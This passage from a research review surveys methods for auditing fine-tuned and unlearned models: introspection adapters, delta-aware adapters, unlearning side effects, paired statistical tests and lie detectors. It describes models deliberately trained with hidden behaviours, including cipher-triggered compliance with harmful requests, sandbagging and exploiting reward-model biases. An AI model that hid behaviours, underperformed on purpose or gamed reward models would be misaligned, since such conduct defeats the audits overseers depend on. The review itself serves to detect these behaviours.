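The main test was AuditBench, the benchmark of 56 models with hidden behaviours that Naphade and colleagues also used. An automated investigator with the introspection adapter identified the behaviour in 59% of its attempts, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. The investigator could make ten guesses per attempt, and wrong guesses did not lower the score.

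Another test used nine models trained to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher but behave normally in plain English. A language model condensed the adapter's reports into five predictions. For seven of the nine models, at least one prediction was right in at least one of five runs. The reports described the loss of refusal but never mentioned the cipher.

The adapter also got a Llama model to report 16 of its 52 hidden habits, compared with two without the adapter. Like the model that Kocher and colleagues audited, this one had been trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models. The result is encouraging for audits because one intervention can have several side effects, and the adapter had learned to report only one behaviour per model. But even with the adapter, the model never reported that the habits were aimed at getting high scores from reward models.

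### Invented reports

With the adapter attached, models also report behaviours they don't have. Shenoy and colleagues found this especially common when they attached it to the original Llama, and many of those reports described behaviours from the adapter's training set.

One of the five predictions for one of the cipher models was correct, that the model complied uncritically with requests, and the grader therefore marked the whole list as correct. Another prediction was that the model played down medical emergencies, which the researchers describe as a common hallucination. The list also included inconsistent refusals and a relentlessly negative tone. An auditor who didn't know the correct answer would have had no way to rank the five predictions except by testing each one.

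*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) argues that confidently naming the wrong behaviour is worse than reporting nothing, because it misleads the audit instead of just failing to help. The paper classifies wrong reports by type, separating invented behaviours from harmless remarks such as "my knowledge has a cutoff date". Its method greatly reduced invented behaviours, but they remained the main type of wrong report.

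The rate of false reports determines how much a report is worth as evidence. Shenoy and colleagues tested two models trained to sandbag, meaning to underperform on purpose, which ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify reliably. The adapter's answers claimed some form of sandbagging 33.0% of the time, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that do not sandbag. Suppose that an auditor believes 5% of models sandbag and gets one such answer. The probability rises to

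$$\frac{0.05\times0.330}{0.05\times0.330+0.95\times0.158}\approx 10\%.$$

That is enough to justify a proper test of the model's abilities, but far too little to count as a finding. More answers from the same model would add less evidence than this calculation implies, because they are not independent. The answers the models gave also tended to copy the wording of the training examples. For instance, some claimed that the model gets current events wrong unless the prompt includes a password, although the real models had no such rule.

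The adapter's reports also depend on the models used to train it. When the training set included harmless role-play, the share of correct reports on one group of AuditBench models fell from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%. The researchers suspect that so many harmless examples taught the adapter not to report harmful behaviour. *WaXup* (2026) found that an adapter trained on 520 versions of Qwen3-14B quickly memorised them. Adding averages of existing models to the training set raised the score on the hardest part of AuditBench by only 0.36 percentage points.

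A report may accurately describe a behaviour that the intervention did not cause. Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters on two models that already had a hidden behaviour, and the adapters still reported it in 8 to 10% of answers. An auditor who took such a report as a description of the intervention would blame the intervention for something the original model already did.

### Shifts that nobody planted

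All of these tests concerned behaviours researchers had planted. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, asked instead about changes in safety, whether or not the fine-tuning was meant to cause them. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Of these, 121 were versions of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights.

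Each fine-tuned model and its original answered 1,523 harmful requests from four public safety benchmarks, sorted into 13 categories such as cyberattacks, fraud and copyright infringement. GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model, scored every answer from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance. The measured shift in a category is the fine-tuned model's average score minus the original's.

Shifts smaller than 0.08 count as "largely unchanged". Larger shifts make the model "slightly" safer or riskier, and shifts of 0.60 or more make it "substantially" safer or riskier. On average, the models had become riskier in many categories but safer on copyright. The spread between models was often larger than the average shift, so an auditor can't assume that a particular model followed the trend.

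The labels are less certain in small categories. Political persuasion has only 20 prompts, so a single answer that goes from refusal to full compliance moves the average by 0.20 and changes the label from "largely unchanged" to "slightly riskier". In the violence category, which has 327 prompts, the same change would move the average by 0.01.

Some of the shifts were probably intended. Judging by their names, several of the Qwen training models were tuned to refuse more, and one contains a planted falsehood about baking. The 12 Qwen models kept for testing seem closer to ordinary use. They include models for Stata programming, medical exam questions and Turkish Wikipedia, and none has a name that suggests safety training. To avoid splitting related models between training and testing, the researchers put all models by the same owner in the same group. This doesn't exclude every near-copy,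 since one test model has almost the same name as a training model from another owner.

### The original computation and the change as separate inputs

In an ordinary introspection adapter, the extra branch reads only the layer's input $x$. With $h_0=W_0x$ for the original weights' output and $\Delta h_i$ for what fine-tuning adds, the layer computes

$$h=h_0+\Delta h_i+BAx.$$

Later layers receive only the sum of what the original weights produce and what fine-tuning adds. A value of 2.1 could be 2.0 from the original weights plus 0.1 from fine-tuning, or 2.1 from the original weights and no change from fine-tuning. Goel and colleagues had already suggested a design that gives access to the model's internals both with and without the fine-tuning.

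Yoshida and colleagues built one for models fine-tuned with adapters, and called it the Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter. It processes the two parts separately before combining them:

$$h=h_0+B\,\big[A_0\,\mathrm{LN}(h_0)\,;\,A_\Delta\,\mathrm{LN}(\Delta h_i)\big].$$

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each part so that the original output doesn't swamp a small change. The semicolon joins the two results into one longer list, which $B$ turns into an output of the right size.

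Separating the original output from the change seems to matter. When the researchers gave both branches the sum of the two, the five-label macro-F1 (explained below) for unseen models and categories on Qwen fell from 32.5% to 17.5%. It fell about as far when both branches received only the original output or only the change.

### Unseen models and unseen categories together

The researchers trained the adapter on nine of the categories and held back four: financial harm, sexual content, copyright and political persuasion. The hardest test, and the closest to an outside audit, used the four held-back categories and models the adapter had never seen. The adapter received a question such as "How did your safety boundaries shift for election-related persuasion or interference?" but none of the harmful requests. The table shows how well each method predicted the direction of the shift (safer,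 unchanged or riskier).

| Method | Qwen accuracy | Qwen macro-F1 | Gemma accuracy | Gemma macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 33.3% | 32.5% | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| Always the commonest label | 48.4% | 21.7% | 51.0% | 22.5% |
| Asking the model directly | 22.3% | 12.9% | 31.8% | 18.0% |
| Classifier on internal states | 45.0% | 39.4% | 47.1% | 33.1% |
| Ordinary adapter | 47.0% | 33.8% | 43.6% | 36.7% |
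| Delta-aware adapter | 56.3% | 43.5% | 51.9% | 26.3% |

Asking the model directly worked worse than guessing. This may be partly because the scoring program rejected any answer that didn't contain exactly one of the five label phrases.

The commonest label is evidently "largely unchanged", since always giving it scores the same with three labels as with five. A method could therefore be right about half the time without ever finding a side effect. Macro-F1 corrects for this by computing an F1 score for each label and averaging the three with equal weight. On Qwen, always answering "unchanged" gives

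$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{2\times0.484\times1}{0.484+1}+0+0\right)\approx 0.217,$$

because it finds every unchanged case but no safer or riskier ones.

On Qwen, the delta-aware adapter had the highest accuracy and macro-F1. On Gemma, its accuracy was less than one point above that of always answering "unchanged", and its macro-F1 was below that of random guessing. It probably answered "unchanged" most of the time. The ordinary adapter was less accurate on Gemma but had a much higher macro-F1, so it must have recognised more of the real shifts. It would therefore be more useful to an auditor looking for side effects.

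Even the Qwen result rests on only 48 measured shifts, from twelve models and four categories. Its 7.9-point lead over always guessing the most common label amounts to about four correct predictions. If the shifts were independent, the 56% accuracy would have a sampling error of about seven points, but the error is probably larger because shifts in the same model are probably related. Gemma has only 36 shifts, and its lead amounts to less than one correct prediction.

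The adapter did better when only the models or only the categories were new. It was right 72.6% of the time on unseen Qwen models in familiar categories, compared with 64.6% for always guessing the most common label. It was right 66.9% of the time on familiar models in unseen categories, compared with 43.7% for the same baseline. The second gap is larger, but the adapter had been trained on how those models shifted in nine other categories. A model that became riskier about fraud may well have become riskier about financial advice too, so the adapter could have done well by using what it had learned about that model.

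These modest scores are better evidence of reliability than most of the higher scores for planted behaviours. The adapter had to predict a model's benchmark performance without seeing the benchmark's prompts, and the researchers compared each prediction with that model's measured result. Many of the true answers were "unchanged", so false alarms lowered its score, unlike in the MNEME test on unlearned models.

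### A classifier can read much of the same information

Yoshida and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict the shift from the fine-tuned model's activations as it read the question. These did better on average than the delta-aware adapter for familiar models in unseen categories, but worse in the two tests with unseen models. The classifiers don't produce text, but an auditor who only wants a label could reasonably start with one.

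This result also bears on whether the adapter's answers are introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined experiments in which models seemed to report their own internal states. Classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models, so the models may have been working out the answers from the text. This objection has less force against introspection adapters, because the same question has different correct answers for different fine-tuned models, so the information has to come from inside the model. For a report to count as introspection, Singh and colleagues also require the model to represent its own states, which accurate reports alone can't show. But an accurate report is useful to an auditor however the model produces it.

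Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found a possible sign that a model's reports can be trusted. In models that accurately reported their learned preferences, the internal components that mattered for making decisions were more similar to those that mattered for reporting those preferences. The finding comes from one controlled setting, and applying it to introspection adapters would require new tests.

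### What written reports add

An auditor can't tell which requests to try from a label such as "slightly riskier", so Yoshida and colleagues also trained the adapters to write reports of 200 to 300 words. GPT-5.6 Luna compared the answers of each fine-tuned model with those of its original and wrote ten reference reports per category. It then graded the adapters' reports on how much of the reference reports they covered and how well the reference reports supported their claims. Both adapters' reports were much better than those produced by asking the model directly, and the delta-aware adapter had the highest combined score for both model families in all three tests.

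In one example about cyberattacks, the delta-aware adapter reported that the model still refused most direct requests but would help write ransomware negotiation messages and persuade a user to enable Office macros, a common route for malware. This report scored 5 out of 5, while the ordinary adapter's vaguer report scored 3. An auditor could test such specific claims within minutes.

However, this example comes from a familiar category, and the adapter had trained on reports about 99 other Qwen models answering the same cyberattack prompts. If most of those models had the same weaknesses, a stock report about a typical Qwen model would also score well. The researchers did not grade a stock report for comparison, so the grades don't show how much of the text was specific to this model. They did have a baseline for the labels, which was the most common label.

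### What an auditor would need to use it

Building the dataset required collecting and scoring about 327,000 answers from the fine-tuned models and the two original models. An auditor with a single model could run the 1,523 prompts on it and get a measured result instead of a prediction. The adapter makes more sense for a company that hosts thousands of fine-tuned versions of the same model and wants to decide which to test first.

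It also works only within one model family. Yoshida and colleagues trained separate adapters for Qwen and Gemma, and a new original model would need its own collection of fine-tuned versions with measured shifts. Hugging Face has many fine-tuned versions of popular open models, but an outsider auditing a commercial model would usually have none. The delta-aware version of the method needs the fine-tuning change kept separate from the original weights. If a developer had merged the two, an auditor with the original model could recover the change by subtraction, but Yoshida and colleagues did not test this.

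The labels' biggest limitation for auditing side effects is that every prompt behind them is a harmful request. A model that refused everything, including harmless questions, would count as safer in any category where its original had sometimes complied. The labels also don't measure lost knowledge, so a version of Zephyr that could no longer answer virology questions might still be labeled "safer" or "largely unchanged".

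A researcher could use the same method with other labels, such as measured changes in exam scores or in refusals of harmless questions, and train an adapter to report those. But to predict the damage to Zephyr's knowledge of virology, the researcher would first need dozens of other modified versions of Zephyr with known gains and losses in academic subjects, preferably including some changed by unlearning.

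## What audits with the real data reveal

Two studies from 2026 use the real data to examine the side effects of unlearning. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* compares unlearned image classifiers with classifiers retrained without the forget set. *PreUnlearn* removes a hundred forget sets from language models, one at a time, and tests whether a developer could have predicted the damage. Both find that the damage is worst close to the removed material, where a broad average is unlikely to show it.

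### Why the closest examples suffer most

To show where losses that retraining would have avoided should fall, *Forgetting Has Neighbors* works through a very simple case. A linear model predicts a number by multiplying each feature of an example by a weight and adding the results. The developer removes one example, with features $x_f$, by gradient ascent, which is ordinary training in reverse. Each step changes the weights θ so that the model's error on that example grows:

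$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+2\eta\,e_t\,x_f,$$

where $e_t$ is the current error and η sets the size of the step. The weights only ever move in the direction $x_f$. The prediction for a kept example $x_q$ therefore changes only as much as the two examples overlap, which $\langle x_q,x_f\rangle$ measures by multiplying their matching features and adding the products.

Suppose that the removed example is (1, 0), the model's error on it is 0.1, and η is 0.5. The first step adds 0.1 to the first weight, which raises the error to 0.2. The next two steps add 0.2 and 0.4. The first weight has now risen by 0.7 and the second has not moved. If the model had predicted three kept examples perfectly beforehand, they would fare as follows:

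| Kept example | Overlap with the removed example | Change in prediction | New squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In general, the expected squared error on a kept example exceeds that of the retrained model by

$$\langle x_q,x_f\rangle^2\,c\,\sigma^2+\text{a term that shrinks as the dataset grows}.$$

Here σ² is the noise in the training answers, and $c$ depends on the removed example and the number and size of the steps, but not on the kept example. Retraining without one example out of thousands hardly changes the model, so almost all of this damage comes from the removal procedure.

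Developers often try to repair such damage by training on the retain set as well. The researchers analysed this for a method that gives the forget examples random labels, using a two-class model in which a score of zero favours neither class. In their idealised setting, the repair works perfectly on the kept examples but fails on new ones nearby. Suppose the only kept example is (1, 1), with a correct score of 2, and the removed example is (1, 0). Retraining on the kept example alone gives the weights (1, 1), the smallest that fit. Random labels push the removed example's score to zero, which forces the weights to (0, 2). The two models give a new example at (2, 1) different scores, 3 and 2, but an audit that used only the retain set would miss this because both give the kept example a score of 2.

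### Half the couches removed

For the main experiments, the researchers trained a classifier on CIFAR-100 and removed either 50% or 90% of the couch images. This is harder than removing a whole class, because the model should still recognise the remaining couches. The table gives accuracy on the kept training images, averaged over five runs. Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would have differed without the removed images and applies that change directly.

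| Method | All kept images, 50% removed | Kept couches, 50% removed | All kept images, 90% removed | Kept couches, 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6% | 66.6% | 94.8% | 32.4% |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6% | 74.6% | 97.8% | 17.6% |
| Random labels | 94.6% | 88.2% | 94.3% | 68.0% |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 99.4% | 97.4% | 99.4% | 75.6% |

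With 90% of the couches removed, influence unlearning scored 2.1 points below retraining on all kept images and 81.2 points below it on couches. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so about 50 of the roughly 49,550 kept images were couches. Misclassifying all of them would lower the overall score by 0.1 points.

The researchers also sorted the images by how similar their internal features were to those of the forget set. For most methods, the gap between the unlearned model and a retrained one was widest on the most similar images. *What Should LLMs Forget* found the same pattern in language models.

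It is hard to predict how bad the damage will be from the method alone. When the researchers removed half the images of other classes, influence unlearning left a model that recognised none of the kept oak trees but 97.6% of the kept apples. On photographs of house numbers, removing half the nines with gradient ascent or influence unlearning did not harm recognition of the kept nines. However, the models also still recognised 100% of the removed nines, so these methods had avoided side effects by failing to unlearn.

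An auditor needs a retrained model to tell how much of the lost accuracy on new photographs of couches is due to unlearning. The retrained model recognised 49.6% of these photographs when half the couches were removed from its training data and 17.8% when 90% were removed. This 32-point fall came from having fewer couches to learn from, since no removal procedure was involved. Influence unlearning scored 10.8% in the 90% case, so only seven points of its loss count as collateral damage. An auditor with only the original model would have attributed the whole loss to the procedure. Retraining is still an imprecise baseline, since the 49.6% had a standard deviation of 5.2 points across five runs.

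Random labels do harm because they contradict what a retrained model would predict for the removed images, and this also distorts predictions for similar images. The researchers' remedy, Local Teacher Distillation, trains a small network on the 1,000 kept images most similar to the forget set and uses its predictions as the targets for the removed images. This helped a great deal, but accuracy on the kept couches still fell 23 points when 90% of the couches were removed. With half removed, the method scored 43.0% on new couches, below retraining and also below random labels, which scored 50.2%. But the model trained with random labels still recognised 73.2% of the removed couches, compared with 47.4% after retraining, so part of its better score probably came from incomplete forgetting.

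Anyone with the data can turn this finding into a test. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Kumaran, Unni and colleagues, 2026) selects the kept images whose internal features most resemble those of the forget set and scores them separately. In this test, a method that accounts for which weights matter for the kept data consistently reduced the damage to similar images across eleven settings on CIFAR-10.

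### What an average hides

Suppose that a model answers 70% of 10,000 exam questions correctly, and that an intervention then causes a 30-point loss on 1% of the questions. The average falls by 0.3 points. The standard error of a single score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{10{,}000}}\approx0.46\text{ points},$$

so the drop is smaller than the ordinary uncertainty in either model's score. If the auditor treats the two scores as independent, the uncertainty in their difference is larger still, about 0.65 points.

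But the scores are not independent, because both models answer the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends comparing models question by question, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) says this increases sensitivity without requiring more data. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to models that may have degraded. It counts the questions that only the original model got right, $b$, and those that only the modified model got right, $c$, and ignores the rest. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then about $\sqrt{b+c}/N$, where $N$ is the number of questions.

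In the example, the damage makes $b$ exceed $c$ by 30. Whether that difference stands out depends on how often the models disagree for other reasons. When Kübler and colleagues reran an eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on the same questions, or moved it to different hardware or software, 1.3 to 2.8% of its answers changed between right and wrong. For compressed versions of the model, 4 to 13% changed. The table applies rates in this range to the invented exam.

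| Other disagreements | $b$ | $c$ | Standard error | Chance of a gap this large if the models are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0 | 0.05 points | One in a billion |
| 2% of questions | 130 | 100 | 0.15 points | 3% |
| 10% of questions | 530 | 500 | 0.32 points | 18% |

Pairing therefore helps most when the intervention leaves most answers unchanged. It detected a 0.29-point drop in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's average score on about 20,000 questions after its numerical precision was reduced. But a significant drop in the average doesn't show where the damage is.

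Kübler and colleagues propose a "max drop" test to find damage confined to one task. It scores each task separately, takes the one with the strongest evidence of decline, and simulates how strong that evidence would look by chance. One compressed model had lost only 0.11 points on average, and the pooled test did not detect a decline (p = 0.21), but the max drop test did (p = 0.014). They ran three tests on each of 17 model variants, so a single result like this could be luck.

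The max drop test would easily find the damage in the invented exam if the 100 affected questions formed one group. If they were scattered evenly over 100 groups, each group would lose less than one question. So the auditor still has to choose groups that match the damage. The exam also has to cover the damaged subject. Pairing requires the original model's answers, and it can't separate intended losses from unintended ones or show what retraining would have preserved.

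### Predicting the damage before unlearning

*PreUnlearn* approaches the problem from the developer's side. The researchers grouped Wikipedia passages into ten domains and drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They unlearned each set separately from Llama 3.1 (eight billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (seven billion). They tried three methods: gradient ascent, NPO (which trains a model to disfavour the forget text), and UNDIAL (which trains a model to imitate its own predictions with the forgotten words made less likely).

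They then measured three layers of impact using perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. L1 is the impact on the forget set itself, which is intended. L2 covers other passages from the same domain, and L3 covers the other nine domains. Gradient ascent on Llama raised perplexity to 5.20 times its original value on L1, 3.80 times on L2 and 2.42 times on L3. NPO and UNDIAL raised it to at most 1.65 times its original value, even on L1.

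Higher perplexity doesn't always mean lost knowledge, so the researchers also tested the Llama models unlearned with gradient ascent on multiple-choice questions about the passages. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on L1, 3.6 on L2 and 2.9 on L3. The order is the same as for perplexity, but the difference between nearby domains (L2) and distant ones (L3) is under one point. Gradient ascent hurt the model nearly everywhere because it has no retain term to limit the damage.

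The quantity to predict is how much of the forgetting spills over from the forget set $f$ to an evaluation set $e$:

$$\rho=\frac{\log(\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{before}})}{\log(\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{before}})}.$$

This measure is 0 if performance on the evaluation set doesn't change and 1 if it drops as much as performance on the forget set. For gradient ascent on Llama, it is about 0.81 for the same domain and 0.54 for the other domains, calculated from the average figures.

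The researchers computed 80 features for each pair of sets before any unlearning. Some features describe one set, such as its passage length, the variety of its vocabulary or how similar its passages are to one another. Others compare the two sets, such as the distance between their average embeddings. The researchers then trained three standard types of model (ridge regression, random forests and boosted trees) to estimate ρ from these features.

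To test the predictions on new subject matter, the researchers trained on nine domains, leaving out each in turn as a check, and kept the tenth for a final test. The score is R², the share of the variation in damage that the predictions explain. The table shows how the prediction method that did best in the checks on the nine domains did on the tenth.

| Model and unlearning method | R² in the checks | R² on the tenth domain |
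|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The predictions for UNDIAL are very accurate, and the others explain about half of the variation in a new domain. The paper also highlights the result from whichever method scored best on the tenth domain itself. This raises Qwen's gradient-ascent score to 0.75, but a developer could not have known which method to pick.

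The researchers recommend using the predictor to rank risks rather than to estimate exact damage, which seems right, but the rank correlations they report are inconsistent. For UNDIAL, the text gives 0.86 to 0.90 across both models, while a table gives 0.59 for Llama under what it describes as the same procedure. Damage is also measured against the original model, so some of the predicted damage may be loss that retraining would have caused anyway.

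### An estimated topic in place of the forget set

The strongest single signal of damage was the distance between the average embeddings of the forget set and the evaluation set. The damage was smaller when they were further apart. An auditor without the forget set can't compute this distance or any of the other features that compare the two sets.

The auditor might be able to approximate it. Suppose a method such as Diff Mining or *Watch the Weights* suggests a developer removed something about viruses. The auditor could collect public articles on viruses, average their embeddings, and rank other subjects by their distance from that average. *PreUnlearn* also tested a predictor that used only the relation between the two averages, which gives a rough idea of how well this could work. On Llama, the predictor's rank correlation with the measured damage was 0.43 for gradient ascent, 0.35 for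 NPO and 0.60 for UNDIAL, compared with 0.54, 0.56 and 0.59 for the full set of features.

Those figures come from the true forget sets. Predictions based on an estimated topic would probably be less accurate, because public articles on the right subject might still differ from the forget set in passage length and variety, which also helped to predict the damage. The experiments did not test such predictions, and there appears to be no published test of them.

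The predictor was also trained on 90 forget sets for each combination of model and unlearning method, with the damage already measured. An outsider would have to know the method and repeat those runs on the original model. Using distance alone to decide which subjects to test first, then measuring the damage directly on the two models, would take far less work. *RippleBench* does something close to this with its search results.

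### When real data mislead

Real examples can be misleading if the developer chooses them. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*. The researchers made a model unlearn the Challenger disaster, using a simple retain set of questions on related subjects, then tested it on several kinds of question.

| Questions | Original model | After NPO | After GradDiff |
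|---|---|---|---|
| Related subjects, used as the retain set | 27.7% | 76.5% | 44.9% |
| Related subjects, new questions | 36.0% | 20.8% | 13.6% |
| Other facts about the shuttle Challenger | 44.0% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| Unrelated subjects, worded like the forget questions | 36.0% | 26.0% | 6.0% |
| General knowledge | 86.0% | 85.0% | 64.0% |

An auditor who tested the model on the developer's retain set would report that NPO had raised its score by nearly 49 points. On new questions about equally close subjects, the model's score fell by 15 points. The model had learned the answers it was trained on, but its related knowledge had got worse. The effect is stronger than in the linear example, where training on the retain set repaired only the examples in it.

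A more detailed retain set reduced the damage but didn't remove it. After the model unlearned four topics in succession using GradDiff and this retain set, its MMLU score had fallen only from 58.0% to 57.2%, but its accuracy on the facts closest to those topics had fallen from 44.0% to 17.3%.

A sample chosen by subject can easily miss questions worded like those in the forget set. For example, a question about how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres is unrelated to space flight, but it resembles a forget-set question about how long after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) cites earlier work that found the largest effects on questions with similar wording. After unlearning with RMU, the model also reacted to the single word "Challenger" whenever it was capitalised, including in questions about the Challenger Deep, but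 not when it was in lower case.

A developer can also make the test too easy by choosing forget and retain sets that have little in common. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) warns that this makes unlearning look better than it is, because harmful and harmless knowledge overlap in practice. Botox, for example, is both a migraine treatment and a possible weapon. *BLUR* (2025) combines a forget question and a retain question in one prompt, and finds that current methods perform poorly because their designers assumed each prompt would contain only one kind of question.

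Even careful researchers can end up with overlapping data. *PreUnlearn* drew ten datasets from each domain, and each dataset needed 150 passages for its forget, retain and evaluation sets. The smallest domain has 202 passages, so its datasets must share many of them. A passage used to evaluate one forget set could belong to another. Comparing the two forget sets would then count intended forgetting as a side effect, unless the researchers had excluded the shared passages. A retain passage in the evaluation set would instead hide damage.

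Finally, a held-out set may leave out the people the side effect hurts. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (2026) removed a demographic group from three versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and tested them on photographs of celebrities. The bias moved to other groups, and more to those of the same gender than to those of the same age. CLIP represents young women as more similar to older women (a cosine similarity of 0.945) than to young men (0.885). A developer who removed data about young women and then tested on a general sample of young people could miss most of the harm to older women. Similarly, a held-out set of English requests would have missed the Circuit Breaker model's gibberish in Ukrainian.

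## How far these audits can replace real held-out data

With the real data, researchers could test the model on the examples closest to the removed material and see the damage there. A data-free method could replace this audit if it found the same damage without raising many false alarms. The table compares the main methods. "Target" means what the developer set out to change.

| Method | Access | Original model needed? | Target needed? | Damage it can show | Check on false alarms | Real data used for scoring |
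|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour test (Richter and colleagues) | Answers | Yes | No, but the auditor picks one behaviour | A shift in that behaviour | Original against itself, under 5% | Classifier scores on answers to public prompts |
| Output test (Ribero and colleagues) | Outputs | Yes, or a retrained one | No | Any difference, without a description | Random splits, but harmless retraining also set it off | Retrained image classifiers |
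| Described differences (Pope and colleagues) | Answers | Yes | No | Changes in free text on the chosen prompts | Correction for many tests | None for real interventions |
| Questions by distance (*RippleBench*) | Answers | Yes | Yes | Lost facts around a topic | Human checks of the questions only | None |
| Model inversion | Weights | To find disagreements | To test for relearning | Trouble with typical images of a class | A model retrained without the class | Real test images |
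| MNEME (Kassem and colleagues) | Activations | Yes | No | Subjects whose features changed | None with a harmless change | Exam scores by subject |
| Weight directions (*Watch the Weights*) | Weights, activations | Works best with it | No | Strong changes in the weights | Ordinary conversations, under 2% | Questions about the erased material |
| Diff Mining (Kocher and colleagues) | All token scores | Yes | No | Words that became likelier | Matched controls in a later study | None, planted subjects |
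| Introspection adapter (Shenoy and colleagues) | Weights | Yes, plus many tuned versions | No | Behaviours like those in its training | Models without the behaviour, 15.8% for sandbagging | None, planted behaviours |
| Delta-aware adapter (Yoshida and colleagues) | Weights, with the tuning kept separate | Yes, plus many tuned versions | No, but the auditor names a category | Safer or riskier answers to harmful requests | Many correct answers were "unchanged" | Scores on four safety benchmarks |

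The evidence in the last column is the weakest. Researchers in these cases never measured side effects on held-out examples and then counted how many a data-free method had found. MNEME and the delta-aware adapter come closest, because researchers compared their predictions with measured losses in exam subjects or measured changes in safety. But those measurements came from public tests, which an auditor could simply run. The inversion studies used real images from the classifiers' own data, but only to grade synthetic images or to test forgetting.

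These audits are also weak where unlearning does its worst damage. *RippleBench* tests for lost knowledge but requires knowing which topic was unlearned, and most methods that work without this information detect things a model has gained. The best remedy is probably to guess the topic from the model's weights and then generate questions around it, but researchers have tested these two steps only separately.

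The checks on false alarms are mostly too easy, since few of them involve a harmless update. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026), which audits whether fine-tuned records are gone, uses a stricter test. It compares the suspected change with how much a model changes when developers refit it independently or give it a routine update. The same test would suit audits of side effects, because a difference that appears just as often after an unrelated update is not evidence that the audited update did harm.

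### What more access, queries or computing can buy

An auditor who can't get the data may be able to negotiate for another resource instead. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how far one resource can substitute for another. They varied how much of a model's internals the auditor sees, how many queries the auditor gets, and the size of the auditor's detector, a small neural network trained on labelled examples. "Data" in the title means queries, not training data. They ran each combination 64 times with different random draws. When two combinations reach the same score, comparing them shows how much more of one resource makes up for having less of another.

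The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. The detector used 4 to 100 queries to estimate the gap in each of 1,650 small classifiers trained to have different gaps. For detectors with at least 10,000 weights, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the gap runs from 0 to 1. Larger detectors cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and access to the hidden layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

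This makes sense, because the gap is a property of the outputs. An auditor could estimate it without any detector by subtracting one group's average from the other's. With $n$ queries split evenly between the groups, the standard error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n/2}+\frac{0.25}{n/2}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt n},$$

which is 0.5 for 4 queries and 0.1 for 100. Activations do little to reduce that error. The benefit of a larger detector is partly an artefact, because 100 queries became an input of 5,450 numbers and the smallest detectors had layers one neuron wide.

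The second task was to catch a dishonest developer who answers the auditor's query with the model's real response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 more classifiers and chose substitute inputs that flipped the prediction but kept a similar level of confidence. With access only to the prediction, the detector had an AUC of about 0.50 (chance level), and neither more queries nor a larger detector made up for the missing access. Averaged over the other settings, the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 to the AUC, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the first layer 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

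Those figures depend on how carefully the developer cheats. When the researchers took the nearest input with the opposite prediction, without matching confidence, the raw score alone gave near-perfect detection. An auditor would need much less access to catch a careless developer than a careful one, but wouldn't know in advance which kind they faced.

The third task used four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The detector was trained on 100 to 3,000 transcripts in which the system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and then had to decide whether a reply was a lie. The table gives the average AUC for the largest detector.

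| Audited model | Text only, 3,000 transcripts | Text and word probabilities, 3,000 | One hidden layer added, 100 | One hidden layer added, 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 70B | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

On Mistral, 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities but no hidden layer gave a better result than 100 transcripts with one hidden layer. With every sampled layer open, 100 transcripts gave 0.896, slightly better than 3,000 without any. Gemma broke even, although Goyal and colleagues call Mistral the exception. On Llama and Qwen, 3,000 transcripts without the layer were worse than 100 with it, and the gap on Qwen was very large. Layers beyond that one added 0.01 or less each on average, and a detector 25 times larger added at most 0.035.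 How well extra queries make up for missing access therefore varies from model to model, even for the same task.

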